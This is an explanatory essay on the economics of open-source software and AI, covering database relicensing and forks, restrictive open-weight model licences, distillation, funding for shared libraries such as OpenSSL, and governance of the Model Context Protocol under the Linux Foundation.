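Three months after the change, Amazon released DocumentDB, which accepts the same commands as MongoDB but contains none of its code. RedMonk argues that the timing shows MongoDB had not needed the SSPL, though some commentators took the release as proof that it had. According to RedMonk, Amazon could not have built and tested a new database in three months, so it must have started while MongoDB was still under the AGPL. That licence had evidently been enough to keep Amazon from using the code, though neither licence stopped it from competing.

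Elastic, which makes the search program Elasticsearch, blamed its own licence change on Amazon, which had been selling Elasticsearch as a service. Within ten weeks of the change, Amazon launched OpenSearch, based on the last openly licensed version. Elastic lost little outside help, because its own employees wrote more than 95 per cent of the added code both before and after the change. But its largest competitor now had an equivalent program that anyone could use for free. In September 2024, shortly after Elastic added the AGPL as a licence option, Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation.

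HashiCorp's Terraform sets up cloud computing from written instructions. HashiCorp first released it under an open licence, then switched to the Business Source License (BSL), which lets companies use Terraform internally but restricts them from selling it as a service or building it into competing products. Each version reverts to an open licence after four years. Several small companies that had built their products around Terraform could not wait that long, and within a month of the switch they launched OpenTofu, an open-source alternative based on Terraform's code.

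In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people from 11 organisations each made at least five changes to it, and according to Foster none of them had previously contributed to Terraform. Spacelift wrote more than half of the new code. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that the financial firm Fidelity has since moved over 50,000 Terraform state files, the records of what the program has set up, to OpenTofu. It also cites a late 2024 survey, run by Spacelift itself, in which 38 per cent of Terraform users were evaluating or carrying out a move. IBM bought HashiCorp for $6.4 billion in February 2025 and kept Terraform under the BSL.

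Redis, the company behind a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, had much more to lose. In 2018 it promised that the core program would always stay under its permissive licence. When it broke that promise in 2024, it argued that it had sponsored "the bulk" of development while most commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, according to ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the “only way to compete”*. Foster's figures support the claim about development when measured by lines of code, but not by the number of individual changes. In the year before the licence change, regular contributors employed by Redis added 80 per cent of the new lines, although a few very large changes inflated that share. They made 28 per cent of the individual changes, while regular contributors from other companies, including Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent, made 54 per cent.

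All of those outsiders stopped contributing regularly to Redis within six months. Some of them had started Valkey eight days after the announcement, with public support from their employers. In its first year, Valkey had 52 regular contributors from 13 companies, and 22 of those contributors had worked on Redis.

Redis added the AGPL as an option in May 2025. Heise online's *Redis* reports that the company's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said the 2024 change had by then served its purpose. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had recently rejoined the company, gave a different reason, saying the software community had never accepted the SSPL. Neither man cited Valkey as the cause, but RedMonk finds it implausible that the fork played no part. The Stack's *Redis reverts to open source* reported that Valkey had more than 700 contributors by then and that its backers included Amazon,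 Google and Oracle.

### Whether relicensing paid

RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined the accounts of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which relicensed parts of its data-streaming software in 2018. Revenue kept growing after the licensing changes, but no faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was profitable at the time.

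These results do not show that relicensing failed. If a company relicensed because it expected hosts to take its customers and slow its growth, steady growth would be a success. RedMonk acknowledges that nobody can observe what would have happened under the old licences. The sample is also only four companies, and one of them, Confluent, has no public accounts from before it relicensed. At most, the figures are evidence that stricter terms do not produce a jump in sales.

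The effect of relicensing on contributors depends on who was writing the software. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026) compared the year before relicensing with the year after for MongoDB, Terraform, Kibana (Elastic's program for displaying data) and Confluent's Schema Registry. Activity stayed level or fell slightly, and the most active outsiders did not leave in large numbers. The outcome at Redis was different, but in these four projects the owners' employees made most of the changes, so there were few outside contributors to offend.

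Foster used bookmarks and copies on GitHub as a rough measure of popularity and found that relicensed programs lost popularity relative to their forks, more so with OpenTofu and Valkey than with OpenSearch. The difference may be because a foundation ran OpenTofu and Valkey from the start, while Amazon owned OpenSearch for its first three years.

Lasting forks are still rare. Foster found only five from about 18 relicensed projects, and all five came from the licence changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Voss, a software blogger, credits the success of Valkey and OpenTofu to narrow, stable and well-documented interfaces. Programs that worked with Redis could connect to Valkey unchanged, and OpenTofu could read Terraform's files and use its plugins. Users could therefore switch easily, but somebody also had to pay engineers to maintain the forks. Amazon, Google and Spacelift had a commercial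 reason to pay them because all three sold services that depended on the software.

### Android

Google keeps control of Android mostly through contracts. It publishes the core system's code under the permissive Apache licence, so any manufacturer can build a phone with it. But the Play Store, Maps, YouTube and the background services many apps rely on are proprietary. Few people outside China will buy an Android phone without them, and a manufacturer that wants them must sign Google's agreements.

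In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over three practices. Google required manufacturers that wanted the Play Store to install its search app and Chrome browser. It paid some large manufacturers and mobile networks not to install any other search service. It also barred any manufacturer that installed Google's apps from selling even one device with an unapproved version of Android.

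That last rule made forking nearly useless to an established phone maker. The Commission found that Google's rule had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices that ran Fire OS, Amazon's version of Android. The licence allowed manufacturers to use the code, but one with ten successful Android models would have risked losing the Play Store on all ten, and with it most of its business, if it had tried Fire OS on one more.

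Google then changed its European contracts to let manufacturers sell devices with forked versions of Android alongside their ordinary ones. It also began to charge for its apps, which it had previously supplied free, bundled with search and its browser. In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the Commission's decision but rejected the finding about exclusive payments and set the fine at €4.125 billion. Google appealed to the Court of Justice, and in June 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the court to dismiss the appeal.

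Android's open code was worth little without Google's apps, as Huawei found in 2019 when American trade restrictions cut its new phones off from them. Huawei could still use the published code, but its phone sales outside China fell sharply, and it went on to build its own operating system and app store. Since March 2025, Google has also developed Android entirely in private, publishing the code once a release is ready.

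### Model licences, clause by clause

AI developers have mostly relied on licences instead. When Meta opened Llama 2 to commercial use in July 2023, it required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. Very few companies were that large, and nearly all of them competed with Meta. The threshold applied only to user numbers at the release date, so a start-up that passed it later would keep its rights to that version.

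Moonshot's first unusual licence clause, for Kimi K2 in July 2025, required only credit. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently. Maffulli (2025) asked on the Open Source Initiative's discussion list, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, whether the clause was acceptable, since people were already arguing that it broke the definition of open source. Complying cost no money, but a large company might not want to advertise a supplier's name to its own customers.

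Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* has much stricter terms for hosts. A company needs a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it or any of its affiliates gives outsiders direct access to language models and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. Because the limit counts all the group's income, a firm that earned $19 million from renting out processors and $2 million from hosting models would exceed it, even if K3 brought in only a few thousand dollars. The clause covers any commercial purpose, so a large cloud company would need an agreement even to use K3 for a single feature in its own accounting software.

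The company that reads contracts could use K3 without paying because it offers lawyers a finished product with the model built into particular features, which the licence explicitly distinguishes from hosting. It would have to show the Kimi name only if the product passed the limits on users or revenue that K3 keeps from K2. Purely internal use is exempt from both rules, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

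| Licence | Who needs permission for commercial use | Required label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at release | None; Llama 3 added one |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Nobody | "Kimi K2", in very large products |
| Devstral 2 (2025) | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | Everybody | "Built with MiniMax M2.7" |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Model hosts whose group earns over $20 million a year | "Kimi K3", in very large products |
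| Muse Model License (2026) | Model hosts with over $20 million in yearly revenue | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| MIT or Apache | Nobody | None, but copies must keep the legal notices |

The clause for hosts addresses the problem MongoDB and Redis had. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. The blog expects Moonshot to take a share of the hosts' income. Moonshot could not serve everyone itself and had to temporarily stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch.

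The first prices suggest that the clause may have weakened competition. On 27 July 2026, the day the weights came out, OpenRouter listed seven providers for K3. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Providers that owe Moonshot a share of their sales have less room to cut prices. But they may have matched Moonshot's price because K3 was scarce and demand was high, so one day's prices are weak evidence.

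Collecting money from hosts also exposes Moonshot to American law. A host that only downloads a public file has no dealings with Moonshot, and Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat such a download as an exempt transfer of information. Once a host signs a contract and pays Moonshot, the US government can more easily block the deal as a transaction with a foreign adversary, or forbid it by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

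MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, imposed stricter terms. It changed the licence label on its M2 model from standard MIT to "modified MIT", as MiniMax's *Update LICENSE* records. For M2.7, MiniMax (2026) allows personal, academic and non-profit use but requires prior written authorisation for any commercial use. Individuals may still run the model on their own machines to write software, but the contract company would need permission before selling its first subscription.

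Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open resembles Moonshot's more than Llama's. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Developers who adapt the model or ship it inside their own software pay nothing, but the licence bans military and critical infrastructure uses. Llama's licence excluded only a few giant rivals, but now that Meta sells access itself, the new licence restricts ordinary hosting companies. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) notes that Meta also keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

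Some firms still release models without restrictions. In July 2025 Alibaba's new Qwen models had Apache licences and Z.ai's had MIT licences, and permissive terms were still common among the most-used models in August 2026. Some developers license smaller models permissively and restrict larger ones. Mistral released the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2 under the Apache licence, but its licence for the 123-billion-parameter Devstral 2 gave no rights to companies earning over $20 million a month. Alibaba's licences for Qwen 3.8-Max follow the same pattern.

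Competition between model developers limits how strict these terms can become. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability, because Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen had become serious alternatives (*7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, 2026). The terms were just restrictive enough to make a developer choose something else. Competition has this effect only while someone keeps releasing a comparable model on easier terms.

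### Why models are harder to fork

A host that rejects K3's terms can keep running the older Kimi K2.5, whose licence requires a label but no agreement. It can fine-tune and compress K2.5 and sell access to it indefinitely, but K2.5 won't satisfy customers who want a model as good as K3.

The people who forked Redis started with code they could read and change line by line, so a few dozen engineers could fix a fault or add a feature without rebuilding the rest. Nobody can improve a model's weights that way. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new style or a narrow skill, but a general improvement usually takes much more training, as well as data and methods that most developers keep private.

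Some rough arithmetic shows what the computing alone might cost. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token:

6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ calculations

If one graphics processor does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the job takes about 2 million processor-hours. It would take a thousand processors twelve weeks and cost about $4 million at $2 per processor-hour.

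A group of cloud companies could easily afford that, so computing for a single training run is only part of the obstacle. The estimate leaves out failed experiments, researchers' salaries, data collection and the later training that teaches a model to use tools. K3 is also nearly three times the size of K2. The group would have to keep paying, because a successor that took a year to build would arrive several model generations late. OpenTofu could survive on modest funding partly because a tool for setting up servers does not become obsolete in six months.

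Developers often build on each other's weights, and many have published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. But most of those models adapt a particular version and do not replace Alibaba as the source of the next one. In software, a credible fork can push an owner back towards an open licence, as Valkey probably did with Redis. If the developer of an open-weight model restricts later versions, users' main option is to switch to another developer.

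### Copying through the front door

A developer that never publishes its weights still reveals information about its model through the answers it sells. A rival can collect answers to a large number of questions and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The rival does not get the original weights, but it can skip much of the work of finding out what good answers look like.

The price of access does little to prevent this. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $40,000, plus a smaller amount for the questions. Ordinary customers would leave at prices far too low to deter a well-funded laboratory.

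Providers therefore rely on contracts and on monitoring how customers use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Providers can also check who their customers are, limit unusual volumes of requests, look for accounts that seem to be working together, and hide or shorten the reasoning a model writes before its answer. These measures can also make things harder for honest customers. If a provider hides the reasoning, the contract company has less information when it checks why the model flagged a clause.

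On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to a Reuters report from November. The technique is common, and Meta and Google used it to make Muse Glimmer and Gemma. But they distilled models they owned, while the American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms.

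The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American providers get better at blocking distillation. But limits on Chinese companies' access to chips could also widen the gap, which would make the cause hard to identify.

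In his August essay, published before the agencies made their accusation, Zuckerberg favoured easier access to training data over limits on foreign open models. Easier access would help Meta compete with Chinese laboratories, but it would not stop a rival from distilling a closed American model.

Databricks, an American company that sells data and AI services to businesses, now places a similar prohibition on Moonshot's own models. Its customers may not use Kimi models or their outputs to train competing ones. The Kimi K3 licence itself has no such clause, so anyone who downloads the weights can distil the model freely.

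## Who pays for shared protocols and common software

Valkey and OpenTofu survived because companies selling services built on them paid engineers to maintain the projects. Much common software has no such sponsor. A library that encrypts web traffic or records errors helps thousands of companies a little, and each can use it without paying.

### A tool that costs 10

Suppose five firms would each gain 3 from a shared tool that costs 10 to build. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 2 and come out 1 ahead. But a firm that built the tool alone would lose 7, so none would do so. Each would also prefer the other four to pay, since it would then gain 3 instead of 1.

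An agreement can solve this free-rider problem. If each firm promises to pay 2 provided all five pay, a firm that refuses saves 2 but loses a tool worth 3 to it. This works when there are few firms and the cost is fixed. But maintenance is ongoing and its cost isn't fixed, and a firm that stops contributing still has the tool, which gets only slightly worse.

Now suppose one of the five would gain 12. It builds the tool itself and comes out 2 ahead, while the other four free-ride and gain 3 each. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group with one large beneficiary will often provide a common good, at that member's expense, while a large group whose members each gain little usually will not. His remedy for large groups was to give contributors something that others cannot have, such as a trade association's members-only services.

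A shared protocol or piece of common software can be less likely to be funded when two firms would benefit greatly from it than when only one would. If two firms would each gain 12, either would pay for it alone if it had to, but each may wait for the other to pay.

Even a firm that pays for maintenance usually pays for too little. Suppose each engineer who maintains the tool costs 2.5 and adds less than the one before.

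| Engineer | Worth to the largest firm | Worth to the other four together |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4.0 |
| Second | 4 | 3.2 |
| Third | 3 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1.6 |

The largest firm hires three engineers. A fourth would be worth 3.6 to the whole group, more than the cost, but only 2 to the firm that would have to pay. If a charity then pays for one, the largest firm needs to hire only two, so the total is still three.

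*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves that a small transfer of wealth between contributors to a public good leaves total contributions unchanged, because the one who receives the money gives more by exactly the amount that the other cuts back. In the model, contributors care only about the total and about what they have left for themselves. Companies also want publicity and influence, so a grant probably displaces only part of what they would have spent. A grant should do the most good where no company was paying.

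### From Heartbleed to Log4Shell

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In early 2014 it had one full-time programmer, a few volunteers and about $2,000 a year in donations. Consulting brought in more, but always less than $1 million a year. In April 2014, Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, wrote that it needed at least six full-time people.

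He wrote days after researchers had disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for two years. To confirm that a connection was alive, one computer could send another a short message to be repeated back, along with the message's length. OpenSSL did not check that length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive other data from the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

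Six engineers might have cost $1.5 million a year, and several large internet companies had far more than that at stake. By Olson's reasoning, one of them should have paid. Perhaps each assumed that another was already paying, or perhaps nobody with a budget knew how small the project was.

Within three weeks of the damage becoming public, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a fund at the Linux Foundation. Thirteen companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit.

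The fund had existed for more than seven years when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, in December 2021. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could type a specially written line into an ordinary field such as a username box, and when the server recorded it, Log4j would fetch and run a program from the attacker's machine. Volunteers maintained Log4j in their spare time, although companies worldwide depended on it.

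Industry had thus paid to repair the project that had already failed, but had not identified every other project in the same position. Funding maintainers could also solve only part of the problem. Log4j's maintainers released a fix within days, but many companies did not know which of their products contained the software. In 2022, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would stay in use for a decade or longer. That year, the Linux Foundation's security group estimated that a broader repair programme would cost about $150 million over two years, and companies initially pledged about $30 million.

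### Writing it once or 2,000 times

The best-known estimate of what free software is worth comes from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They identified widely used packages from scans of companies' code and, as Tidelift describes, from data on the software that websites run. They then used the size of each package to estimate how much programmers' time it would take to rewrite it from scratch.

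The supply-side value, which is the cost of writing all the packages once, is $4.15 billion. The demand-side value is the cost if every firm that uses a package had to write its own. A package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $1 million to the first figure and $2 billion to the second. Across all packages, the demand-side value is $8.8 trillion, or between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion depending on programmers' wages. Willison (2025) quotes the paper's conclusion that without these packages firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

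The $8.8 trillion estimate overstates what the world would lose if free software vanished, because firms would not each write their own encryption library. A few companies would write one and sell it to the rest, probably at a price far above the cost of copying it but far below the cost of writing it from scratch. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, calls the study behind the estimate fundamentally flawed and points out that the Linux Foundation sponsored it.

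The smaller figure is more useful for deciding who should pay. About 3,000 programmers, 5 per cent of those who contributed, produced 96 per cent of the demand-side value. Paying that many people $200,000 a year would cost $600 million, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2026. Employers already pay many of these programmers for this work. The total is small next to the incomes of the companies that benefit, but it is harder to get those companies to share the cost.

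### Why Google gave away Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs across large groups of machines. It chooses a machine for each program, restarts those that fail and adds copies when demand rises. Google drew on its internal system, Borg, to build Kubernetes and released the code in June 2014.

Google's cloud business was then far behind Amazon's. Customers that had built their systems around Amazon's own tools could not easily leave, but those that used Kubernetes could run much the same setup on any cloud. Google had also seen what could happen when it shared only an idea. In 2004 it published a description of MapReduce, its method for processing very large data sets, and outsiders used that description to build Hadoop. Hadoop became so popular that Google later adapted its own cloud services to suit Hadoop's users.

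In July 2015, Google handed Kubernetes to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Rivals had little reason to assign engineers to a program that Google could redirect or relicense, and the transfer made either less likely. Red Hat and IBM built products on Kubernetes. Microsoft and Amazon joined the foundation in 2017, and Amazon announced its own Kubernetes service that November.

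Those rivals could sell Kubernetes just as Google did. By mid-2020 Google and Amazon both charged 10 cents an hour, or about $73 a month, to manage a group of machines with it. Google also kept charging for machines, storage, networking and databases, on which most customers spend much more. Like IBM with Linux, it shared the cost of one layer and sold the others. The plan made Google a more practical choice for Amazon's customers, though Amazon remained the largest cloud company.

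Google, however, kept Istio, which manages traffic between programs on Kubernetes, out of the foundation until 2022. IBM, which had helped start Istio, complained publicly in 2020 that Google had agreed to hand it over and had not done so.

Meta followed a similar course with PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build and train models. In September 2022 it moved PyTorch to a new foundation, again within the Linux Foundation, whose first board included Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta did not sell PyTorch, and chip makers wanted it to run well on their processors. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2024) found that Meta contributed less after the move, while outside companies contributed more. The increase came from chip makers, whose sales depend on PyTorch. Companies that only used PyTorch in their own products did not clearly contribute more, which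 is what the theory of free-riding would predict. The PyTorch Foundation has since taken in other projects, including vLLM, a program for running open-weight models.

### One connector instead of fifty

An AI agent that searches a company's documents or adds entries to a calendar needs a connector to each program it uses. If every pairing of four agents and fifty programs needed its own connector, programmers would have to write 200. With a common protocol, each agent and each program needs only one, for a total of 54.

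Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that makes its functions available through the protocol. Every new server made Claude more useful, but software companies had more reason to write one if it would also work with Claude's competitors. Competitors that adopted MCP also gained, because they could use servers that others had already written. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it within months.

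Anthropic could easily justify paying for the early work on the protocol without help from other firms. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol* page values all the software in the project at $72.5 million, about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, another fund within the Linux Foundation. The other two founding projects were goose, a framework for coding agents from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving coding agents instructions (Linux Foundation, 2025). The Stack reports that Block had approached the Linux Foundation to find a neutral host for goose, Anthropic wanted the same for MCP, and the two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two.

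### What members pay for

The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its dues. For companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, they are:

| Level | Dues | Seats on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | One each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | None |
| Associate (non-profits, universities, government bodies) | Nothing | None |

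Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken all eight platinum places. Anyone can use MCP without joining, so the foundation offers members extra benefits, much as Olson recommended. Besides their board seats, platinum members get invitations to give keynotes, prominent display of their logos and 100 training vouchers.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that its membership grew from 146 organisations in February 2026 to 305 in October. It has announced at least 43 gold members, including IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and the Gates Foundation. If all gold and platinum members pay the listed price, gold dues total at least $8.6 million a year and platinum dues $2.8 million. Gold members would then contribute about three times as much money as platinum members, but they have only one board seat, compared with eight for platinum members.

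The board controls the budget, strategic investments, recruitment of members and approval of new projects. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, adds that a technical committee with one representative from each platinum member reviews projects that want to join. Nalley works for Amazon and chairs the board.

### Who can change the protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2025) project kept full control of its technical direction and day-to-day work when it joined the foundation, so the board does not decide what goes into MCP. Anyone can propose a change, and a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove core maintainers.

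Both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. In April 2026, four months after the transfer, Delimarsky became a lead maintainer and an Amazon engineer became a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Nick Cooper of OpenAI, another core maintainer, also sits on the foundation's board.

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, these positions belong to individuals, have no time limit and do not pass to someone else at the same company. Only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the rules. The change then needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's approval. Employees of rival companies could therefore outnumber Anthropic's and still be unable to remove them.

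The transfer did make it harder for Anthropic to take the protocol back. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, and the project publishes its code and specification under the Apache licence. Anyone, including Anthropic, could build a closed variant from that code, but Anthropic could not call it MCP. If the lead maintainers began to favour Claude, the other companies could fork the protocol and would have more than enough engineers to continue it. The threat of a fork probably restrains Anthropic more than the voting rules do.

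Users have less influence than any of these companies. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare MCP with earlier technologies meant to act for their users, such as ad blockers and spam filters. In 2019 Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions that limited what ad blockers could do without banning them. Gamba and colleagues worry that MCP's maintainers could settle similar conflicts through technical details, such as what data an agent may pass on, while users have no formal right to challenge the result.

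They go too far in writing that membership tier decides proposals to change the protocol, since maintainers decide those and hold no company seats. But their concern about users does not depend on that claim. They note that the bodies that oversee internet and web standards tell designers to favour users when interests conflict, while the foundation's board has no binding public-interest mandate. The foundation also has no duty to publish its budget decisions, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of its income pays for maintenance.

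### The first year under the foundation

Most of the work comes from employees whose companies have a use for it. Amazon contributed Tasks, an extension for jobs that take an agent a long time. Google and Anthropic jointly direct the software kit for the Go programming language, according to the Go project's *Contributing to the Go MCP SDK*. OpenAI and Anthropic developed MCP Apps, which lets a tool display forms and charts inside a conversation. The two companies proposed that extension together in November 2025, before the transfer, although Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance with making their collaboration possible.

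*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counts more than 2,500 contributors to MCP, while the foundation's page lists 17,327 from 3,688 organisations. The foundation's count probably covers more kinds of activity. It may also include older code that the project absorbed, since the page dates the first contribution to July 2019, five years before MCP existed.

A new version of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026. Previously, a server sometimes had to keep a record of each conversation with an agent, so later requests had to reach the same machine or one that shared its records. Now each request carries the information needed to handle it, so any machine can answer. That makes large services cheaper and simpler to run, which helps cloud companies and their customers. The change broke some existing programs. To make later changes less disruptive, the project promised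 at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule of two releases a year.

Monthly downloads of the official software kits rose from 97 million at the time of the transfer to nearly 500 million in July, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The later figure covers more programming languages, and automated systems repeatedly download the same kit, so the number of users grew by a smaller, unknown factor. Still, MCP clearly had no trouble attracting support after Anthropic gave it away, and every large member sells something that works better with it.

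### AI finds the flaws and maintainers fix them

Older libraries often lack sponsors with as much to gain, and AI has added to their maintainers' work. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that OpenSSL's security inbox was receiving about 70 reports and enquiries a month by August 2026, up from about nine. If each takes four hours to check, the work has grown from 36 hours a month to 280, which is nearly two full-time jobs, not counting repairs.

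Many of the early AI-written reports of software flaws were worthless. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, ended its programme of payments for reported flaws in January 2026 because AI-written reports had flooded it. Since the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations access to stronger security models, more of the reports have been correct. Correct reports still take maintainers time to handle, and researchers with the same tools often find the same flaws. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, described the Linux kernel's private security list as "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicates.

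When someone uses an AI model to find a flaw in open-source software, they get the credit and the AI company gets a customer and a demonstration of what its model can do, but the maintainer has to check the report. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites computing researchers who warn that coding tools also create more review work, while many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep.

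AI companies have begun to pay some of this cost. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from donors including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic had already promised $1.5 million to the Python Software Foundation, and in April it announced $4 million for open-source security organisations. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. These credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they do more to help find flaws than to give volunteers time to fix them.

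At $200,000 a year per engineer, $12.5 million would pay for about 62 engineers for one year. Some of the money for open-source security does pay for engineers. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes a programme, begun in May 2026, that pays for security engineers to work within projects such as Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. These engineers check reports before maintainers see them and help write the fixes.

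Those who find bugs can also do more of the checking themselves. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the security firm Chainguard, removes duplicates and sends maintainers reports in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

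Much more money is available when a company has customers to protect. In May, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, backed by $5 billion, 400 times the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million in grants. It aims to secure the versions of open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Other users will benefit if the fixes return to the original projects, but a small library that no paying customer has asked about may get nothing. The grants matter most for those libraries, but they are small for the number of libraries that need them.

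### What stays behind when the tools move

Suppose the contract company has connected Claude to its document archive, its calendar and two legal databases through four MCP servers. If it switches to another model whose software supports MCP, it can keep using the same servers. If each connector would otherwise take two days to rewrite, that saves eight days of an engineer's time. The company would still need the three weeks for adapting prompts and retesting, because a different model may pick the wrong tool or misread what the tool returns.

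The protocol also has no standard format for exporting a chatbot's record of its users' past conversations and preferences, so moving it depends on what each provider allows.

Accounts and permissions stay with the provider too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a directory of more than 950 servers, controls that let an administrator connect a whole organisation at once, and private links to servers inside a company's network. Other providers can build similar features on the open protocol, but a customer that switches has to set up and approve them again. Most agents run on their provider's machines and can call only the servers the provider permits. A customer can avoid that restriction by running its own software, but then has to maintain it.

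Popular servers can also become hard to replace, because an agent that depends on one company's data will still depend on it after a change of model. *MCP in Practice*, by Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, examined 2,874 MCP servers in 2025 and found that the top ten had 45.7 per cent of the servers' GitHub stars, which programmers award to projects they like. Stars measure interest more than use.

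Easier connections may even strengthen lock-in to models. A company that can add a tool in an afternoon will probably give its agents more work, and its staff will learn more about how one model does that work. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, this kind of experience keeps a customer with its supplier. Although MCP saves customers from rewriting connectors, it also encourages them to build the agents that are hardest to move.

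## When firms share safety tools, tests and warnings

The commercial benefit of sharing safety work is less clear than that of sharing a protocol like MCP. A test for deception can help or embarrass a developer, depending on whether its model passes, and a warning about a new attack helps competitors as much as the firm that noticed it. Frontier developers still publish a good deal of safety work, but they decide what to publish mostly by considering what a rival could learn from it and whether it could damage the firm.

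| What a firm can share | Who benefits most | What a rival learns | How sharing could hurt the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Anyone who tests models | How the firm tests, but not how it trains | Outsiders may publish bad results for its own models |
| Content filters | Deployers too small to build their own | Some of what the firm treats as harmful | Attackers can practise on a copy |
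| Watermarking | Publishers, platforms and readers | Very little | Forgers may learn to remove the mark |
| Research papers | Other researchers, including rivals | Sometimes how to build a better model | It may lose its lead or reveal a fault |
| Incident reports | Firms with similar systems | Which defences failed | Lawsuits, lost customers, stricter rules |
| Vulnerability findings | Owners and users of the flawed software | What the firm's models can do | Attackers may act before there is a fix |
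| Access for outside testers | Customers, governments and the public | Little, if the testers keep secrets | The testers may find something serious |

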